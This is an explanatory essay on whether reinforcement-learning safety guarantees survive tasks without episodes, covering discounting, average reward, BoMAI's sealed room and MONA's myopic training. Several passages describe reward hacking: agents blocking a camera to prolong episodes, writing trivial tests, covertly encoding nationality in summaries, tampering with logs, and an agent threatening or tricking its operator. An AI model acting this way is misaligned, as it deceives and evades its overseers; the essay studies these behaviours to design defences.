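# Which AI safety guarantees hold when a task has no end

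## Episodes, unending tasks and what a guarantee assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or machine that acts on its surroundings) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers have proved several results about these agents that matter for safety. Some show that a certain kind of extra reward speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Others show that an agent trained over a short horizon gains nothing from long-range schemes, or that it has no reason to resist an off switch. Each result guarantees that the behaviour has a stated property if the environment and the training meet stated conditions.

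Safety guarantees commonly assume that the agent's experience comes in episodes, which are stretches of activity that end with the environment returning to a starting condition. Many real tasks have no such end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as cases where the designer does not control the environment and so cannot reset it. Whether a guarantee still holds for such a task depends on how its proof uses episodes.

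### States, policies and episodes

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state at each time step covers the robot's position, its battery charge and which patches of floor are dirty. The robot picks an action, receives a reward (for example, 1 for every patch it cleans) and enters a new state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of rewards, weighted or not, that the designer sets the agent to maximise.

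A video game divides into true episodes. When the player loses, the game reloads, and nothing from the last round affects the next one. The vacuum cleaner's days are not true episodes, because a vase it breaks on Monday is still broken on Tuesday, even if the owner puts the cleaner back on its dock every night. A task that runs with no end and no reset is called a continuing task. Wan and colleagues also use the term when a reset does happen but is treated as an event within the run, so that the rewards after it still count. An example is a cleaning robot that gets caught in cables and asks someone to carry it back to its dock.

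Some papers also use the word "episode" when nothing resets. *NEORL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns from a single trajectory and divides that trajectory into "artificial" episodes. Between episodes, the learner updates its model of the environment and picks a new policy, while the physical system continues from its current state. These boundaries only mark when the learner updates, so they can't serve as the real resets that some proofs rely on.

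### Three ways to add up reward

Over an episode of n steps the designer can simply take the total:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected G. Without an end this breaks down, since a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total. Discounting is one remedy. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks a reward's weight for each step it lies in the future:

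G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its face value. The other remedy is to give up on totals and ask for the reward per step in the long run, the average reward or gain:

g(π) = lim E[R₁ + … + Rₙ] / n, as n → ∞

where π is the policy and E stands for the expected value. Theorists dispute which of the two suits continuing tasks better, but the choice can certainly change the answer. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, built a small environment to show this. The agent chooses once among three paths. The first pays 2 per step after a short delay, the second pays 10 after a longer one, and the third pays 11 after waiting one step more than the second. Over five steps the paths total 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With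 discounting at γ = 0.9 they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is. On average reward the third wins. Lowering γ to 0.2 puts the first path back in front. A claim that some safe policy is "optimal" therefore means little until its author names the objective.

The gain can also be calculated from how the agent divides its time among states. Under a fixed policy in a well-behaved environment, the share of time the agent spends in each state settles to a fixed value, and these shares make up the policy's stationary distribution. The gain is the average of the expected rewards in each state, weighted by these shares. A vacuum cleaner that spends 60% of its steps cleaning, for a reward of 1 per step, and the rest charging, for a reward of 0, has a gain of 0.6.

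Nothing temporary shows up in that number. A windfall of a million on the first day leaves the gain where it was, because the average spreads it over an unlimited number of steps. The bias records what the gain leaves out. It is the total by which a policy's early rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average, starting from a state s:

b(π, s) = lim E[(R₁ − g) + … + (Rₙ − g)], as n → ∞

when that limit exists. If the vacuum cleaner starts on a full battery, earns 1 on each of its first five steps and can expect 0.6 per step from then on, its bias from that start is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, picture the total reward after many steps as a straight line with the gain as its slope and the bias as its intercept. Among policies with equal gain, the one with the highest bias is the natural choice.

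The bias matters most in tasks that do end. A standard way to write an episode as an endless run is to add a final state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward. Every policy that is sure to reach that state then has an average reward, or gain, of exactly 0, so the gain alone can't be used to distinguish a good episode from a bad one. The policy's bias, as Dewanto and colleagues note, equals the total reward before the end.

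### Environments where mistakes last

An environment is communicating if, from any state, some policy can bring the agent to any other state. A weakly communicating environment may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves permanently, whatever its policy. In a communicating environment, the best achievable gain is the same from every starting state. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) relies on this fact. A bad start in such an environment lowers the agent's bias but not its gain, provided the agent goes on to act well. This no longer holds if the environment contains a trap, which is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which it cannot achieve good results. The general class of environments, called multichain, allows traps. In this class, the best gain can differ from one starting state to another, according to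 *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026).

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the usual order of these classes, each contained in the next: ergodic, unichain, weakly communicating, multichain. In an ergodic environment every policy keeps returning to every state, and in a unichain one each policy settles into a single recurring set of states. An author who assumes ergodicity therefore assumes that no mistake is permanent, which is a large part of what a safety guarantee ought to establish. The assumption is common, and Hisaki and Ono (2024) make it for every policy in *RVI-SAC*, a learning method for average reward, "to simplify the discussion".

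Ordinary tasks can contain traps. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test, cannot stand up again once it has fallen over. Wan and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee the quality of the policy it learns in such an environment. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) mentions a robot that breaks the glasses it is learning to clean. Other states are traps only in practice. In one test by Wan and colleagues, a simulated humanoid had to rise from the floor in an environment where recovery was always possible in principle. Without resets, one standard algorithm stayed for long periods in a small, low-reward region because it explored too little to get out.

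### What a boundary gives a proof

An end followed by a reset serves four distinct purposes in a proof, and a substitute may serve one of them but not the others.

Ending an episode makes the sum of its rewards finite, which allows totals to be compared and limits the effect of any one decision. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts n steps, no decision within it can change the total by more than n. Discounting by a factor γ < 1 gives a similar limit, 1/(1 − γ), but an undiscounted task that never ends has no such limit.

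The reset also gives the learner a fresh start, and much of the statistics of learning depends on this. A learner needs samples whose errors tend to cancel in order to estimate how an environment behaves, and the standard bounds on those errors apply most easily when each episode begins independently of the last. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) studies learning without resets in environments with unknown dynamics, where losses can vary arbitrarily from one period to the next. With resets, earlier work had kept regret, the shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, to the order of √T over T episodes. Marin Moreno and colleagues found no earlier finite-time guarantee for this setting without resets, and obtained one of order T^(3/4), measured against policies that return the agents to their initial distribution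 of states after each period. For 10,000 periods, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 instead of 100. The proof also requires at least two identical agents that do not interact, because a single agent starts each period exactly where it ended the last, so its periods are not independent.

That difficulty does not arise in every case. Sukhija and colleagues prove a regret bound for a single unbroken trajectory, with known costs, but they assume that the system's energy stays bounded under every policy the agent may try. This assumption partly replaces resets, which would otherwise keep the system from diverging.

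Fresh starts also help in practice by keeping the learner near familiar states. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated swimmer with no resets, then with random resets at probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per step. By their measure, the best of these reset rates improved the final reward rate of three common algorithms by roughly 370%, 460% and 1,380%. Much of the trouble without resets came from an angle in the swimmer's body that had drifted to about −50 radians, or several full turns. The learner kept receiving values it had never seen, even though the posture was familiar. When the researchers wrapped the angle back into a single turn, performance without resets rose by similar or larger percentages.

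The third job is to limit what the agent's actions can affect. If nothing carries over between episodes, no action in one can affect the next. A designer can let an agent make a mess in training, and an agent that optimizes only for the current episode has no reason to pursue a plan that benefits a later one. Robot manipulation experiments show how much performance can depend on this separation. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, fine-tuned large pre-trained robot models on simulated tabletop tasks of 80 steps each, in which the robot puts a named object on a named receptacle. When the scene reset after every task, a model called OpenVLA reached 65% success. With a reset every 320 steps it reached 37%, and with a reset every 2,560 steps, 0%. Between resets, each task began with the layout left by the previous one, and objects gradually scattered until some lay beyond the robot's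 reach.

In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues took a second model that already used automatic resets of the robot's arm and added a rule that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach. Success rose from 14% to 64%, which suggests that objects the robot could no longer reach explain much of the loss, though not necessarily all of it. A second follow-up found a benefit to carrying the scene over from one task to the next. Models trained with a reset every 320 steps handled unfamiliar layouts better than models trained with a reset after every task.

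Finally, a boundary gives the task a last step. No reward can follow it, so the value of any state after it is 0. From there, a theorist can work out the best action with one step to go, then with two, and so on back to the beginning. Kaelbling and colleagues use this procedure to find the best way of playing a set of slot machines for a known number of pulls. The last step is equally useful for any scheme that gives the agent extra reward early and takes it back later, because it sets a deadline for taking it back.

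When a task has a time limit, the best policy may change as the remaining time shrinks. A vacuum cleaner with one minute left, for example, has no reason to recharge. Relying on an ending is also sound only if the ending is real. Experimenters often cut a run short just to restart it, and a learner that treats the cut-off as a true ending wrongly records the future as worthless. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) summarises a result by Pardo and colleagues, who showed that confusing the two distorts the learner's estimates of value.

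### A courier robot and three kinds of claim

In a simple invented example that combines these ideas, a courier robot chooses at each step whether to travel carefully or fast. Travelling carefully earns 1 per step and carries no risk of a breakdown. Travelling fast earns 2 per step but carries a 1% chance of a breakdown at each step, so a robot that always travels fast lasts 100 steps on average.

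The description must also say what happens after a breakdown. The episode may end with a terminal penalty, which is a negative reward given once. A mechanic may instead put the robot back to work in the same run, with a reset cost for each failure. Or the robot may stay broken, in which case the breakdown is a trap. Hisaki and Ono had to choose for simulated walking robots that fall over. A run that stops earns zero forever afterwards, so its average reward is zero. They therefore reset the robot after each fall and applied a reset cost. The size of the penalty needed to keep the courier careful depends on what follows a breakdown and on which objective the designer has chosen.

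Different claims can pass for a guarantee that the courier is safe. One is that careful travel is the best policy, which depends on the environment and the objective, not on what any robot has learned. Another is that a particular learning algorithm will converge on careful travel. This can be false even if the first claim is true, because the algorithm may never find the best policy or may not keep it. On a task of reaching for a target without resets, one algorithm that Wan and colleagues tested learned a decent policy and then failed catastrophically in half of its runs. Kaelbling and colleagues call proofs of eventual convergence "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since they put no limit on how long the algorithm may perform badly first.

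The remaining promise is about conduct along the way, for instance that the courier will break down no more than five times in its first year. Regret is the usual measure here. For a continuing task it compares the rewards collected so far with what the best gain, g*, would have brought:

regret after n steps = n·g* − E[R₁ + … + Rₙ]

If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, n, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But regret grows in proportion to n if the robot can break for good while learning, however well the algorithm reasoned before the break. Regret also counts only lost reward, so it doesn't measure harm that the reward leaves out.

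A designer who trains a policy in a simulator can neglect this last kind of claim, because crashes there do no damage and the policy goes into service only once it is finished. An agent that learns on the job has no such period of harmless practice. Kaelbling and colleagues already considered it usually inappropriate to assume that an agent with a long existence in a complex environment has a learning period in which mistakes do not count.

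Good behaviour during a run does not show that the policy is good either. Eysenbach and colleagues let an agent practise catching a ball in a cup without ever resetting the environment. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent held it there and collected the maximum reward, and it never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup.

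## The view that the boundary should be kept

If a safety guarantee depends on episodes and a task has none, the designer can impose a time limit. The courier robot's work never stops, but its owner can train it to maximise reward over the next 25 steps and ignore anything later. Such a limit can rescue proofs that would otherwise fail. It is also useful because the most dangerous strategies tend to take a long time to produce reward, and a short limit makes them worthless to the agent whether or not anyone has thought of them.

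Suppose that the courier robot can tamper with the log of its deliveries. The tampering takes 20 steps, during which the robot earns no reward, and afterwards the false log earns it 3 per step instead of the 1 it would earn honestly. Over n steps, honest work earns n and tampering earns 3(n − 20), so tampering earns more only if n is greater than 30. With a limit of 25 steps, tampering earns 15 and honest work earns 25. In a run without end, the average reward per step is 3 for tampering and 1 for honest work, even if the tampering takes a thousand times as long.

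The limit at step 25 applies to what the training counts, so a designer can impose it even on a task where nothing resets and every broken vase stays broken. The length of the episode still matters, though. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power, considers a model trained on month-long episodes. If the model seeks reward within the episode, it has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward before the month ends.

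### A room with one door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a sealed room to enforce the limit. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in the room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a maximum number of steps. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, which ends the episode before opening the door, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

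The episode must end before the door opens. If the door opened while the agent could still earn reward, the operator might go out and, knowingly or not, carry out a plan of the agent's that raised its later rewards. Because the episode ends first, the agent has already received all the reward it was trying to maximise before its actions can affect the outside world. Power outside the room is therefore of no use to it, and Cohen and colleagues call it "unambitious" in this sense. If the operator leaves early, the agent loses the remaining reward, so it has some reason to keep the operator inside, but the cap on steps limits how long it can do so.

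The outside world never resets. The operator may act on the agent's advice and change the world in which the next episode begins, and BoMAI keeps its record of all earlier episodes, so these are not true episodes. The safety argument requires only that the score for each stretch be final before the agent's actions can affect the outside world and those effects can return to the room. It therefore applies to a single unbroken history, as long as the room stays sealed during each stretch. An agent that drives a van, sends email or edits a shared codebase affects the outside world at every step, so it cannot do its job inside such a room.

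Even inside the room, the agent must learn that plans to affect the outside world are useless. BoMAI learns how its world works by comparing a huge number of candidate world-models with its experience. At the start of each episode, it uses the most probable model to plan for that episode's reward. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with a probability that depends on how much the agent expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would.

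A difficulty remains because the computer has to store the rewards somewhere. In one world-model, the reward may be the number the operator typed, and in another, the number in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models make the same predictions, so the agent can't learn from experience which is right. Under the second model, the agent might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell.

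Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the agent's initial beliefs. Each world-model is a program with ℓ cells of memory for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory for calculations between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks events in the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells cut a model's initial weight by a factor of 1,024.

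A world-model is "benign" if an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Under the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that the candidate models include the true environment, which makes the collection so large that nobody could run the algorithm. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues offer modest evidence for the memory assumption. Among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

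The theorem gives no time by which the agent becomes unambitious. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They concede that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, and that it might threaten the operator with harm outside the room. They reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents the result again with the same room and door.

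Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally from the memory cell that a diagram of causes and effects may show that an agent has nothing to gain from an action without establishing that the agent will avoid it. The same caution applies to the next proposal, because its main theorem is about such a diagram.

### A horizon of one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does not use the room. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from Google DeepMind and targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. The paper focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The courier's tampering is one example, because falsifying the log earns nothing until later deliveries go into it.

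Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA keeps the action's own reward and replaces the rest with a judgement. In state sᵢ at step i, it trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ by this rule:

maximise rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, rᴬ, is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how far the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If the courier stops to collect a spare tyre, it gets no immediate reward, but an overseer who sees why the tyre is useful can approve. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The researchers let the agent act, add the approval to each step's reward, and then train on each step separately, so that later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions.

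Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper describes how the method changes the agent's incentives. In the paper's formal sense, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if that variable lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to a quantity the decision is meant to maximise. Under ordinary training, an action affects all later states, and these affect rewards that the action is meant to maximise, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward up to the final step, T. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state on which its present action earns reward, and the two parts of that reward. The action still influences later states, but those states do not affect anything the action is meant to maximise.

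The theorem mentions a final step T, but the MONA half of the proof does not use it. If the run never ends, the chain of later states grows without limit, but none of those states affects the reward for action i. The theorem therefore needs no reset, no discounting and no assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Removing the end makes the problem worse for the ordinary agent, which then has reason to control infinitely many states.

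Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the total future reward the expert would go on to collect. This competence guarantee is harder to extend to an unending task, because that total may be infinite. The overseer then needs some way of weighing an unlimited future, such as a discount factor, even though the agent does not need one.

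The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behavior. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem doesn't rule out every multi-step hack either, because the first step of one may happen to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidental hacks much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. A model may also learn to plan far ahead even though its training never directly rewarded this.

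### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, small programming problems to solve in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A fixed language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program and earned reward according to the share of its own tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten times with each method. Both methods used the same rewards, with the score for the tests serving as approval, but only ordinary training let the program's reward influence which tests the model wrote.

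After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times over. For a problem that asked for a list in sorted order, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Because the tests were correct, it lost little or no reward in the first step. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It collected less of the reward used in training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. It had also tried easy tests during training, but the training had not reinforced them.

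The researchers arranged this task to make the hack likely. They told the model that it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and the length penalty probably made the shortest program more attractive. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can remove this kind of hack, but not how often the hack would arise elsewhere. The model could also still use a one-step hack, which MONA does nothing to prevent, by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns a stored answer.

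The second experiment involves longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole and collect twice. Ordinary training led to this trick, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for agents with neural networks, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

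The camera's only function was to end the episode, so the agent hacked the task by keeping the episode going. An ordinary agent has an incentive to interfere with any boundary that depends on events in its environment. MONA's one-step limit is part of the training calculation, so the agent cannot postpone it by moving boxes.

Farquhar and colleagues then varied the agent's horizon between 1 and 50 steps, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could look further ahead before it began to hack. As in the courier's arithmetic, the longest safe horizon depends on the shortest worthwhile hack, which a designer does not usually know. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked, and MONA trained it to stop, so MONA's success can't be explained only by the agent's failure to discover the hack.

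However, the approval in this experiment was unusually good, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the job perfectly. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, and without any approval it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. An overseer who knows less has to choose between a less capable agent and a longer horizon with more opportunities for hacks.

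### An overseer who sees the results

Theorem 3.1 depends on the overseer approving or rejecting an action without looking at its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the overseer does look at them, in a task where a language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The designers did not want nationality to affect the decision, but in the training data the rewarded decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

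When a language model rated the summaries, MONA produced decisions that did not depend on nationality. The researchers then replaced the rating with an outcome: a frozen model, which training could not change, decided on the loan from each summary, and the reward for its decision served as the approval. Training still optimized only one step ahead, and the agent had no reason to coordinate with its later self. Yet the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which the frozen model's decisions followed. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too. In terms of the theorem, the new approval restored a causal path from the action, through later events, to the reward for that action.

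Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a less restrictive version, which they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action would be if the agent carried on. Riskier versions get the prediction from a prediction market or by simulating the rest of the task. In the riskiest, the overseer lets the task run in the real world and scores each action by the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

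An unending run tends to push the overseer towards that far end. In the programming task the rater was fixed and never saw the outcomes, but whoever supervises a courier at step 10,000 has seen the results of thousands of earlier steps. A rule can require the overseer to score every action immediately and never revise the score, but it is much harder to stop the overseer from learning from those results. Suppose the courier tries something unfamiliar, the log then shows more deliveries, and the overseer approves more readily the next time. The score for the first attempt has not changed, so the theorem still holds for that action. But training now reinforces whatever makes the log look good, including tampering with it, because the overseer is passing reward from outcomes back to actions, which MONA had stopped the training algorithm from doing.

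None of the MONA experiments included an overseer who learned from results during the run. One precaution would be to freeze the overseer's standards except for updates based on evidence the agent could not have influenced. However, frozen standards go out of date as the environment changes, and independent evidence may be hard to find in a long run. MONA's guarantee does not require resetting the environment, but it does require keeping the overseer separate from the results, and an unending task does not automatically provide that separation.

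Heath has begun testing approval from a learned model. Two classifiers estimate how likely an action is to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the estimates serves as approval. The best version produced no hacking in the camera task but achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly did one run per setting. Heath points out that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack", so it remains unclear whether learned approval is safe or merely too weak to teach anything. The method also needs examples of the hack, whereas MONA was attractive because nobody had to recognise a hack.

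### How much work fits into short tasks

Carlsmith, thinking mainly of the research needed to make AI safe, argues that much valuable work does not need agents that pursue distant goals. If it did, limits on the horizon would be of little use. A model can write a paper under close supervision, run a short experiment, look for bugs in a codebase or attack a system to test its security, all without caring about anything beyond the task.

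Carlsmith extends the argument to distant goals. In the example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. They ask an AI for a plan and then, as events unfold, for each next step. The AI cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion, not about whether the person makes the money. If the person can recognise good suggestions they could not have thought of, and the AI cannot seize control of the reward, then its best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that really do lead to the money.

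If the judge is too easily convinced, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but do not work, rather than plans for a takeover. This milder failure is fairly common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a conversational model on single replies scored by a learned reward model. The scores kept rising, but performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. Training over whole conversations gave much the same curves, so the length of the horizon made little difference to this problem.

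There is also a practical reason to prefer short tasks for today's agents. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long bioinformatics projects, found that every combination of model and software scored lower on subtasks further from the start of the session. This supports dividing up the work, although better models might remove the difficulty. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a dialogue agent learned best with a look-ahead of two steps, because a shorter one missed delayed effects on the user and a longer one added noise. However, that method estimates the effects by simulating how the conversation continues, so its training is short-sighted but lacks the protection MONA gets from ignoring outcomes.

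A short horizon limits what an AI can learn even when the overseer is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it, because no human overseer would have approved. They accept this limit because it also excludes harmful strategies that are equally hard to understand, and in 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems in use at the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes short-sighted training among its safety measures but warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning.

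*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) shows what developers gain from training on whole tasks. It tracked language models as they trained on the final reward of a task with several steps. On one set of programming problems, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average score of the individual steps fell by 0.097. An overseer who approved only steps that scored well by themselves might have prevented both changes. It is unclear from the figures whether the lower-scoring steps were hacks or sensible sacrifices, and an overseer in an unfamiliar domain would often be unsure too.

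Commercial incentives favour the longer horizon. Carlsmith expects people to want AI that makes a company as profitable as possible over a year, and worries that developers who train for such goals directly will outcompete those who do not. Current practice already departs from MONA's rule. According to *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), training for reasoning models typically starts from rewards for the final outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, finds that developers who reward single steps usually add a reward for the final result. That combination matters because the ordinarily trained model in the first programming experiment also received a reward for each step and still learned to write useless tests.

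If developers who keep the boundary lose out to competitors, the remaining option is to require every developer to keep it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that tests are unlikely to expose the danger in such agents. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Both proposals depend on deciding where one task ends and another begins. A developer can give an agent a thousand short tasks in a row, each starting where the last one stopped. Whether the agent has an incentive to plan across them depends on which rewards were counted in training, and an inspector who sees only the agent's actions may be unable to tell whether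 it has that incentive.

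## The view that discounting or a long-run average can replace the boundary

A hard limit is one way to decide which rewards training counts. Discounting and average reward are two others, and neither needs a last step. Some researchers therefore think that most results about episodes still apply to unending tasks once restated for the right objective, though they disagree about which objective is right.

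### Discounting as a soft horizon

When γ is close to 1, the next 1/(1 − γ) steps carry about 63% of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) therefore treats a discounted problem as quite similar to one with episodes of roughly that length.

Discounting an endless run by a factor γ per step gives the same expected total reward as stopping the run at random. Suppose that a run has no discounting but ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. It reaches step t with probability γ^(t−1), which is also the weight that discounting gives to the reward at step t. The stopped run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

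A soft horizon still gives distant rewards some weight. The courier that falsifies its log earns nothing for 20 steps and then 3 per step instead of 1. Its discounted total is 3γ²⁰/(1 − γ), against 1/(1 − γ) for honest work, so tampering earns more if γ is above about 0.947, which corresponds to a horizon of about 19 steps. If the false log earned 300 per step, tampering would earn more at any γ above about 0.752, a horizon of about four steps. With a hard limit of 20 steps, tampering earns nothing, however large the later reward would have been.

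### Horizons in place of episodes

The same stopping rule can provide the repeated trials that a statistical proof needs. Suppose the learner treats a list of candidate policies as slot machines with unknown payouts. It follows one policy and, after each step, picks again with probability 1 − γ, or about once per horizon. The undiscounted reward it collects between picks is an unbiased estimate of the discounted reward the policy would earn from the state where it took over. Methods for playing slot machines, some of which allow payouts to change arbitrarily over time, then ensure that the learner's average loss against any single policy on the list shrinks towards zero.

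Horizons have now replaced episodes, but the state of the world carries over from one horizon to the next. This lets the agent keep what it knows about its actual circumstances, but it also makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. The guarantee compares the reward the agent gets from each moment on with the reward a rival policy would get from the same moment, starting in the state the agent has already reached. If the courier breaks down for good on its first day, every rival policy would also get nothing from then on, so the guarantee still holds.

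A long horizon also leaves the agent few trials. If the horizon is a year and there are a hundred candidate policies, the agent needs about a century to try each policy once. An agent that explores for a whole horizon has used up most of the time it cares about.

Osband and Van Roy explain why learners in unending tasks rarely use artificial episodes of a fixed length. If the episodes are too short, the agent may never learn a policy whose benefits take longer to arrive, and if they are too long, it is slow to act on new data. Each switch of policy may also lose some reward, and with switches at fixed intervals the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. The usual remedy is to keep a policy until the agent has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, which makes switches steadily rarer.

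A proof for real episodes may fail when the point at which each episode ends depends on the data. In posterior sampling, the learner starts each episode by drawing a guess about the environment from its current beliefs, and then follows the best policy for that guess. Over episodes of a fixed length, overly optimistic and overly pessimistic guesses cancel on average. An earlier proof for unending tasks assumed that they would still cancel when the length varied.

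Osband and Van Roy refute this step with an environment that pays either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. The learner draws a new guess after its first reward or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. A wrong guess of 0 therefore lasts one step, and a wrong guess of 1 lasts 1,000. Each happens a quarter of the time, so the expected error is 0.25 from guessing too low and 250 from guessing too high. They conclude that the theorem might still be true but was only a conjecture.

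### An identity that removes the discount factor

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and several collaborators want to drop discounting from the objective. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue for doing so in tasks such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. Their argument relies on a short mathematical identity.

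Under a fixed policy, let v(s) be the expected discounted total from state s, let r(s) be the expected reward there, and let P(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′. Then

v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) v(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Now average both sides over the policy's stationary distribution. The average of r(s) is the gain, g. Write V for the average of v(s). If the agent's present state follows the stationary distribution, its next state follows the same distribution, so the average value of the next state is V too. This gives

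V = g + γV, and therefore V = g/(1 − γ)

Because the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, ranking policies by V gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever the discount factor.

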